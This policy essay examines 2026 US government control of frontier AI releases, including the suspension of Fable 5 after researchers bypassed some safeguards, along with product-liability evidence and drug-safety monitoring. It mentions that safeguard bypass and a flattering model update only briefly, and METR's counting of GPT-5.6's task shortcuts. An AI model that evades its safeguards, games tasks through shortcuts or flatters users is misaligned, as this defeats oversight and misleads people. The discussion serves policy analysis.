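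Equipment approval is the closest match for a release licence, because an authority examines one model of a device and customers then use many copies. Supporters of self-certification for AI can cite the FCC's success with it, though the FCC adopted it only after decades of experience with a short list of well-understood harms, on a network whose operators could disconnect a faulty device. A signed declaration backed by penalties might work equally well for a hosted AI model with a known and easily tested fault, but the telephone precedent gives little reason to rely on the developer's declaration when a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

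## Can a government judge releases without published criteria?

Most developers of AI models in the United States have no standard to consult for a frontier release, whereas a manufacturer declaring its telephone compliant can look up the one it has to meet. Since June 2026 the government has delayed one leading model and forced another off the market for almost three weeks, although no statute requires a licence and the public hasn't seen the criteria.

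### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. The section on frontier models covers only their ability to attack or defend computer systems. Under this section, agencies must develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

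The agencies also had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. This access period comes before the release to partners, and the order sets no date for public release.

The same section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore ignore the framework without violating the order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, points out that major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that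 hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers.

The denial had a legal reason as well as a political one. An analysis on the law and policy site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without a statute authorising it, and the order invokes none. Ten days after the signing, however, the government used its existing export control power.

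### Fable 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal bypass, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic warned at the launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such attempts.

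At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone the same day. A hosted model can therefore become unavailable within hours of an order. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers could switch to those.

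The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of the safeguards. Thousands of hours of testing had not removed this weakness, and the government learned of it within three days of release.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new, because several less capable models, including a competitor's, could produce the same results. It argued that no frontier developer could launch anything if governments recalled models over flaws this size. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

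Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good way to judge how much that particular bypass would help an attacker. A regulator could also treat the bypass as evidence about the safeguards in general. If one team could find a harmless way through, another might find a dangerous one, and Anthropic had said the model behind the safeguards had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. These two ways of judging a flaw can lead to opposite decisions, and the directive did not specify which one the government had used.

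Export control was also not well suited to the problem, since it governs who may receive a technology. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans could have kept using the model with the flaw still in it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. A developer that can check could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, and Americans could still exploit the flaw.

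On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe, who had already seen Fable 5 balk at bland questions about pharmaceutical patents, found it even more restrictive after its return.

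The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that had just led another part of the department to restrict the model. Both judgments could be right, since safeguards can be the best available and still not be good enough, but no public standard defined "good enough".

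The return also had conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic publicly promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Unlike the original launch, the relaunch required permission, and its conditions resemble those a licence might carry.

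### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Steptoe reports that the White House approved about 20 organisations, with no public list and no way to apply. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

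OpenAI could legally refuse, but Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market, so a polite request carried an implicit threat. In Conner's view, the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

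The executive order isn't licensing in the strict sense, because no developer has to wait for approval. Yet OpenAI did wait, and a company that expects punishment for going ahead will behave much as it would under a licence. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of both models. This is slightly inaccurate, because the Fable 5 directive relied on export controls and predated the framework. But a developer planning its next launch may care less about the legal source of the pressure than about whether officials can stop the product.

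OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of access process "the long-term default". In its preview documentation, it also argued for wide access on security grounds. The company's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so a delay could leave defenders without a useful tool. The pause kept the model from hospitals outside the group of 20 as well as from criminals. Twelve days is short compared with the years that Americans waited for mobile phones, but an authority that asked for such a pause at every release would cause several delays a year.

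### The framework that stayed secret

Both June releases came before the agencies had finished the voluntary framework, so they show how officials improvised. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reports in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with technology companies the next day. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy said it would focus on the cybersecurity risks of the top American models and exempt open-weight ones.

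The main difficulty was that nobody knew the requirements for release. Dean Ball, who had proposed private certification for frontier developers and served for a time in the Trump administration, had already pointed this out on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), written for the Foundation for American Innovation. He called the system a de facto licensing regime and said that even the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

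A secret standard is better than none, because officials can at least apply it to two companies in the same way. Without a standard, they may treat the companies differently without noticing. The August framework may have solved that problem, but people who can't read it have no way to check. It was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

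Conner's greatest concern is political abuse. He imagines an administration that secretly chooses the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that blocks one company's model while approving one from a company in which the president's family has invested. Some observers suspected that the Fable 5 directive was retaliation, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a supply chain risk. Ball could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

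Conner concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Even an honest regulator has trouble answering such suspicions if it can't point to a rule it applied. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Secrecy may also favour the largest developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the document with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that know the threshold can plan their tests, safeguards and launch dates around it, while a start-up that doesn't may find out that its model exceeds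 the threshold only when officials contact it.

It is unclear how much this matters today. Few small companies can train a model near the frontier, and if the framework does exempt open-weight models, many of the excluded developers have nothing to comply with. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that lost sales in June, are two of the largest. The customers on the preview list gained a clearer advantage, because they had GPT-5.6 nearly two weeks before their competitors.

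### The releases of November

The framework had been finished for three months when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply through two verification programmes for Mythos 5.2, the version without some of the safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both available that day in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

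| Release in 2026 | First users | What is public about the US government's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Everyone, until the shutdown on 12 June | It helped test the safeguards, restricted the model, then approved its return |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | About 20 organisations | It asked for a limited preview and cleared a broad launch in July |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | Everyone | No known account of a review |
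| GPT-6.2, 17 November | Subscribers and developers | No known account of a review |

There appears to be no published account of a US government review of either November release. The government may have examined both models confidentially, as the framework allows. Outsiders can read the developers' own assessments, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

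They can also read a result from Britain's AISI, which tested whether models could mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended simulated company network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in the institute's hardest set, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the series that the US government had delayed in June, failed every one. The result suggests a partial answer to one of Conner's questions, since the framework evidently had not ended all testing by foreign governments.

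On this measure, the government held back the model that was much weaker at attacks and let the stronger one go on sale without any public explanation. Officials may have had good reasons. GPT-6.2 may have better safeguards, a confidential review may have cleared it, or officials may have decided that defenders had used the intervening months to repair their systems. But a third developer preparing a launch in December could not tell from these two cases whether to expect a delay.

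### Why officials might want speed and secrecy

A bypass can spread online in hours, while a formal rule takes months or years to write. If a government had to describe a flaw in open court before acting, it would reveal the flaw to attackers. The Congressional Research Service compares early review of frontier models with how governments treat sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Publishing a classified benchmark could also reveal which attacks the NSA worries about, and would let developers train their models to score well on it without making them safer. Officials may also want discretion because criteria copied from Anthropic's own policy would not have let them stop Mythos Preview.

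These are good reasons to keep some things secret and to let officials act first in an emergency, but not to hide the whole framework. An authority can publish the standard and keep the test questions classified. China already publishes the pass marks for its filing system. The need for speed can explain the lack of detail in the letter of 12 June, but not why the framework was still unpublished in October. Some bills now in Congress would combine a power to block models with a hearing or an appeal to the courts.

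### How a statutory licence might have handled Fable 5

Under a licensing statute with published standards, Anthropic would have applied for a licence before 9 June. The authority might well have approved Fable 5, since the testers had found no universal bypass and CAISI later rated the original safeguards highly. The Amazon report would have arrived after approval, and the authority would have had to decide whether the flaw was serious enough to suspend the licence. Anthropic would have known the test for suspension, received reasons for the decision, and been able to appeal.

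The case is therefore a strong argument for giving any licensing authority continuing powers after release, but it is poor evidence about whether licensing works. Opponents can't fairly blame a statutory licence for a surprise order on a Friday evening or a secret customer list, because a statute could forbid both. Supporters also can't credit the shutdown with preventing attacks, because nobody knows whether the bypass would have led to any.

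Published standards would still be hard to write. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating bypasses. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. A government might give more weight to the last, because it can't undo the spread of a technique. The companies also have an interest in a high threshold for withdrawal, so a regulator would have reason to choose its own weights and cut-offs.

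Even a simple numerical threshold needs a scoring rule. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours if the model's shortcuts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A licence requirement that began at 50 hours would have covered the model only if shortcuts counted as successes.

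## Does the threat of lawsuits make products safer?

Even if an AI developer can't find out what the government requires, it knows that it may have to pay for injuries its model causes. In the earlier example, that prospect was enough to make a developer buy two rounds of testing. Most of the evidence on whether real companies respond this way comes from older products, because courts have decided very few AI cases.

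### The dispute over widely sold products

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits add little to the safety of many popular products. A carmaker whose cars catch fire loses customers, and it also has to meet government safety rules. Liability makes its cars safer only if it leads the company to take precautions it would not otherwise have taken. They expect liability to add the fewest precautions for widely sold products, which journalists, customers and regulators watch most closely.

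They reviewed studies of periods when product liability lawsuits increased sharply in the United States.

| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | More lawsuits over how well cars protect people in a crash | No measurable effect on deaths between 1950 and 1988 |
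| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from about 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed the same |

Liability also made the vaccine twenty times as expensive, and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies compare strict liability with negligence, so they can't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue at all. The products studied are also unusual. Much of the technology that makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, so manufacturers would work on it anyway. Customers often react too late, as with Firestone's defective tyres, which probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits can alert journalists and regulators to such dangers. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite interviews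 from 1983 in which executives ranked product liability above regulation and reputation as an influence on design, though liability often gave them no clear idea of what to change.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that their critics cite no study finding that product liability reduced accident rates. Polinsky and Shavell also deny wanting to abolish product liability for all widely sold products.

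The missing effect is weak evidence that lawsuits do nothing, because most car deaths have little to do with defects and total deaths could easily hide the effect of a modest improvement in design. The study of cars also examined five specific safety problems. Liability was not necessary for any of the improvements that followed, but it seems to have made some of them happen sooner. For AI, these findings are a reason not to expect too much from replacing negligence with strict liability, as the Rhode Island bills would, but they are poor support for a safe harbour that removes liability altogether.

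Popular chatbots fit Polinsky and Shavell's argument in one respect, since user complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its excessively flattering update within days, without court involvement. But like Weil, Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who aren't its customers. Rhode Island's 2025 bill, which protected only such people, would have applied strict liability where it probably adds most to safety.

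### What compensation costs

Victims receive about 46 cents of each dollar that defendants pay in American injury cases, according to a survey that Polinsky and Shavell cite. Most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Other estimates of the victims' share range from 37 cents in an early study of asbestos cases to 57 cents in Texas.

Goldberg and Zipursky answer with the example of an invented driver, Jones, who breaks his shoulder when his brakes fail. He loses $100,000, of which insurance covers $30,000. He settles quickly for $60,000, pays his lawyer $20,000, repays his insurer $10,000, and keeps $30,000. That is less than half of his uninsured loss, but it may matter a great deal to someone who can't work.

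High legal costs are a strong argument against using lawsuits mainly to compensate people. They are a weaker argument against using lawsuits to deter harm, because the manufacturer pays the full $60,000 and its own lawyers, however little reaches Jones. But legal costs also weaken deterrence by keeping people from suing. If expert evidence about an AI model costs $100,000 and the lawyer pays for it out of a one-third fee, the lawyer loses money on any case worth less than $300,000, even if success is certain.

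### Old aircraft whose owners could no longer sue

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this change to isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. Manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier, so they could do little in response to the new law.

They sampled 20,000 aircraft from records for 1982 to 2003 and compared planes older and younger than 18, before and after the change. They allowed for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue reduced accidents by about 11 per cent, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 a year per 1,000 planes. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed a similar fall. As expected, the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a false date of 1987 for the law. A narrower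 comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15 per cent, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. Tabarrok's summary of the published version, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), gives 13.6 per cent.

Owners retired old planes sooner and made fewer night flights, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Part of the improvement therefore came from flying less. Legal incentives could make pilots more careful because many accidents damage only the plane, and the right to sue had worked partly as insurance.

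Manufacturers remained liable for each new plane's first 18 years, so the study provides no evidence that they would design equally safe planes without liability. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) estimate that the cost of liability cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 per cent, and that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. The recession of the early 1980s also hurt manufacturers, so that estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to lawsuits.

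The aircraft law is a reason not to make AI developers pay for all harm. A clinic that builds an appointment assistant can test it on questions about doses and have staff read complaints, but it has less reason to do so if the model's developer will pay for every injury. This argument doesn't apply to a stranger who receives a convincing phishing email written with the model, because she had no say in how the model was used.

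### Suppliers that abandoned implant makers

Liability can also stop a supplier from selling to a whole industry. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money than Vitek. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers, for whom implants were a tiny market, began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

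Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of that risk on US patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not distort the result. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall.

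In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They don't subtract the harm that some of those devices might have done, so the net loss to patients is unknown.

A developer of a general-purpose AI model is in a similar position to DuPont. It sells one product to thousands of companies, many of them small, and can't easily predict what harm each will cause. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw for these reasons. If a developer had to pay all the damages whenever a medical start-up went bankrupt, it might sell to advertisers but refuse the start-up. The new European rules could have this effect when the developer and the start-up are both liable.

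The 1998 exemption is a less convincing model for AI. DuPont didn't decide the shape of the jaw implant, but a developer's training largely determines how a medical chatbot answers, so the developer may be the only company able to correct a fault in those answers.

### When liability encourages research

Moderate liability seems to increase research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers and found that average liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent, but very high costs reduced innovation. The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, since inventive companies may make riskier products and therefore pay more for insurance.

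In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits lasted seven years on average. While one was active, the defendants were about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. Other companies in that category also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and those in other categories were unaffected.

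Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, judging partly by how often incident reports involved death or injury. This is some of the best evidence that lawsuits improve design, and it appeared long after Polinsky and Shavell complained that their critics had no such evidence. It isn't conclusive, because the companies may also have been reacting to the accidents and the publicity.

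The same research shows how closely liability depends on monitoring and licensing. For twenty years the FDA kept incident reports on about 100 categories of device out of its public database, and whether the public could see such reports substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. Lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review also dropped after 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval protected their makers from many claims under state law. An AI licence could weaken liability in the same way if lawmakers or courts let approval block claims.

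Courts may also judge new products too harshly. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that a bias against unfamiliar risks could discourage products that are safer overall. An AI system that made fewer diagnostic mistakes than doctors, but less familiar ones, might face this bias in court.

### Asbestos and the forty-year delay

Asbestos shows how badly the threat of lawsuits can fail as a deterrent, even when a danger is known. A British government inquiry reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it examined had scarred lungs. American manufacturers went on selling asbestos insulation for decades, often without warnings. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

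Such a delay makes future damages look cheap. A company that earns 7 per cent a year on its money needs to set aside only about $131,000 today to pay $1 million in 30 years. Its managers may also expect to retire before then.

Proving the cause was difficult too. Mesothelioma is rare without asbestos, but a smoker with lung cancer could not easily show whether asbestos or smoking had caused it. Workers had also often handled many companies' products. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969. In 1973, more than forty years after the British report, a federal appeals court let his widow collect from several manufacturers without proving whose fibres had made him ill. The ruling made it easier for other workers to sue.

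In 1980 California's highest court had gone further in a drug case, letting victims who could not identify the manufacturer collect from each company in proportion to its market share. Goldberg and Zipursky note that most states refused to extend this rule to asbestos.

The claims overwhelmed the companies. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits pending. The trust that took over its liabilities began paying claims in 1988 and ran short of money within two years. By 1995 it was paying 10 cents for each dollar of a claim's agreed value, and from 2001 only 5. Researchers at RAND estimated that about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by 2002 and that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion, of which claimants kept 42 per cent. By 2011 the US Government Accountability Office counted some 60 trusts with about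 $37 billion in assets. They had paid $17.5 billion on around 3.3 million claims, or roughly $5,300 per claim, though many victims claimed from several trusts.

A companion app that slowly made its users lonelier could raise the same problem of proof even after a much shorter delay. Over five years of use, a person might have changed jobs, ended a relationship and tried three apps. Loneliness has many causes, so her case would be closer to the smoker's lung cancer than to mesothelioma. The start-up that sold the app could also disappear much faster than Johns-Manville did.

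### Faults that a developer can and can't foresee

Asbestos manufacturers knew of a danger and could have acted on it, but a developer whose model has a hidden capability doesn't know what to repair. The law may also excuse the developer for a fault that nobody could have expected, because under the usual American test a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm".

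Courts could remove that excuse. In a 1982 asbestos case, *Beshada*, New Jersey's highest court held a manufacturer responsible for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known about it at the time of sale. The same court sharply limited the decision two years later. Such a rule compensates more victims, but it can't make a company warn about a danger it doesn't know exists.

Liability for unforeseen faults could still encourage precautions that work against many kinds of fault. Suppose a developer knows from experience that one release in 20 has a serious fault its tests miss, and that such a fault does $40 million of damage on average. If the developer must pay for that damage, it expects to lose $2 million per release. Launching more slowly, to a small group of users, would then be worth up to $1 million to it if doing so halved the damage. If the developer doesn't have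 to pay, lawsuits give it no financial reason to slow the launch.

The incentive becomes much stronger once somebody reports the fault. Suppose a developer learns from a hospital that its model has recommended a dangerous dose. The developer now thinks there is an even chance of another $40 million in damage, so a $5 million repair is clearly worthwhile. The report also makes later injuries foreseeable, which helps victims who sue for negligence. The developer can add a filter to a hosted model in days, whereas a device maker may need years to design a replacement and win approval.

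But fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting incidents and can also discourage repairs. Galasso and Luo note that a redesign may help a claimant show that the original product was defective, and that lawyers therefore advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit. In the 1970s Ford altered the fuel tanks of Pintos already on the road, even though this might have looked like an admission of guilt. By then the Pinto fires had received wide publicity and a federal regulator was investigating. A duty to report incidents could put similar pressure on an AI developer that would rather not investigate.

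### Misuse and losses too small for a lawsuit

The threat of liability won't deter developers, even when the danger is foreseeable, if victims can't sue successfully. If a phishing victim identified the model that wrote the email, its developer would still blame the criminal and argue that several other models would have written an equally good one. If the victim couldn't identify the model, courts that wouldn't divide asbestos claims by market share may be equally reluctant to divide fraud losses among AI developers.

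If a shopping agent overcharges ten million people by $30 each, the total is $300 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $30. Some American consumer protection laws would let customers sue together, but Goldberg and Zipursky report that American courts have overwhelmingly rejected class actions for ordinary product injuries since the late 1990s. For small losses like these, a regulator that can fine the developer for the total has a clear advantage over private lawsuits.

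The evidence supports relying on liability mainly for AI injuries that appear quickly, are large enough to justify a lawsuit and leave a record of what the model did. Examples include a household assistant that scalds someone or an agent that destroys a stranger's property, provided the developer can pay. Liability is also useful when a developer knows about a fault but hasn't repaired it. Experience with older products gives little reason to expect that lawsuits alone will make developers careful enough about losses too small or scattered to sue over, slow harm with many possible causes, or disasters whose damages exceed the developer's assets.

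## How soon does monitoring of medicines find harm?

Medicines regulators collect evidence about a drug for as long as it is on sale, without waiting for an injured patient to sue. They call this pharmacovigilance, and decades of records show how long it takes to reveal harm.

Much about a medicine's harms is still unknown when it is approved. Most of the main trials behind American approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, the medical news site MDedge reports. By the rule of three, if a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of liver failure, the drug could still cause 6,000 cases among two million people who later take it. A six-month trial also can't detect harm that takes a year to develop.

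Trial patients are often healthier than the people who take the drug later. The trials of the painkiller Vioxx enrolled few patients with heart disease. But in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8 per cent of arthritis patients aged 65 and over also received medicines for heart or circulatory disease, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*.

### From a report to a regulator's decision

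Monitoring usually starts with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator that someone fell ill after taking a drug. Nobody has to prove that the drug was the cause. Reviewers search the reports for safety signals. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* defines a safety signal as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an illness and deserves investigation.

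The reviewers can then turn to health records, which also cover patients who took the drug and stayed well. In the United States they use Sentinel, a network of medical and pharmacy insurance records that the FDA created in 2008. It held data on 178 million people by 2016, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018), a study of Vioxx. If the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can change the drug's label, warn the public, restrict the drug's use or, in rare cases, remove it from the market.

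Spontaneous reports are crude, but about two-thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009 relied on them, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*.

### A reporting ratio of ten

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It has 50,000 reports about all other drugs, and 100 of those mention liver failure. The shares are 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent, so liver failure is ten times as common in reports about this drug as in reports about the others. Statisticians call this ratio, here 10, the proportional reporting ratio.

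A ratio of 10 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that patients on the drug are ten times as likely to suffer liver failure, because the regulator has counted reports and doesn't know how many people took the drug. Suppose the drug also caused severe rashes that led to another 4,000 reports. Liver failure would then make up only 20 of 5,000 reports, and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the risk to the liver hadn't changed.

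News coverage can instead raise the ratio. If a newspaper article leads doctors to report 40 old cases of liver failure, the ratio rises to about 29, although no more patients have fallen ill. The ratio may also be high because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people whose livers are already failing.

Analysts often calculate several such measures before calling something a signal. In *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events*, Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026) required four measures to agree. This filters out some chance findings, but all four measures use the same reports, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

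### Delays and missing reports

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. After ten years, 30.8 per cent had been the subject of at least one safety action, Fricker reports for the news service ecancer. The 123 actions were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), 59 public safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

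Those 4.2 years include the time the FDA took to investigate and decide, so the first signs of harm may have appeared much earlier. The figure also covers only drugs for which the FDA eventually acted, so it omits drugs that count as safe because nobody has noticed their harm.

Recent figures for cancer drugs look worse, at least partly because they count more kinds of safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 36 of them (69.2 per cent), after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing's team didn't count. Under their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent)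 would qualify.

Mooghali and colleagues' findings also suggest that requiring a safety analysis helps to find harm. A company whose drug gets early approval must run further studies. Where those studies had to include a safety analysis, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 drugs without that requirement. But the FDA may have asked for the analysis because it was already worried about those drugs.

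Most harm from medicines is never reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94 per cent had not been. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, 85 per cent went unreported.

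Reporting rates vary widely by reaction and place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 per cent were reported to the national monitoring programme. In an Australian study of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions to medicines, staff had reported 47.5 per cent of the reactions. A regulator that compared raw totals from two places could mistake better reporting for a more dangerous drug.

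### Vioxx, from approval to settlement

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Merck hoped it would be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and tested this in the VIGOR trial, which gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems. However, about 20 patients on Vioxx (0.5 per cent) had heart attacks, compared with about 4 (0.1 per cent) on naproxen.

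The FDA received these results in June 2000. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The trial's researchers favoured the second explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does.

In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with Vioxx, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Scientists urged the agency to demand further safety trials, but it did not. On 11 April 2002 the FDA had Merck add precautions about heart risks to the label. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol calls this the agency's only significant action.

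Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. In its own trial in patients with colon polyps, those taking the drug had suffered more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo after 18 months of treatment. By the time of the withdrawal, doctors had prescribed Vioxx to more than 80 million people.

Researchers have since gone back to other data to see how early the danger was visible.

| Evidence | When it pointed to heart attacks | Available at the time? |
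| --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions to two Boston hospitals | January 2000 | Researchers analysed them later |
| Merck's VIGOR trial | June 2000 | Yes |
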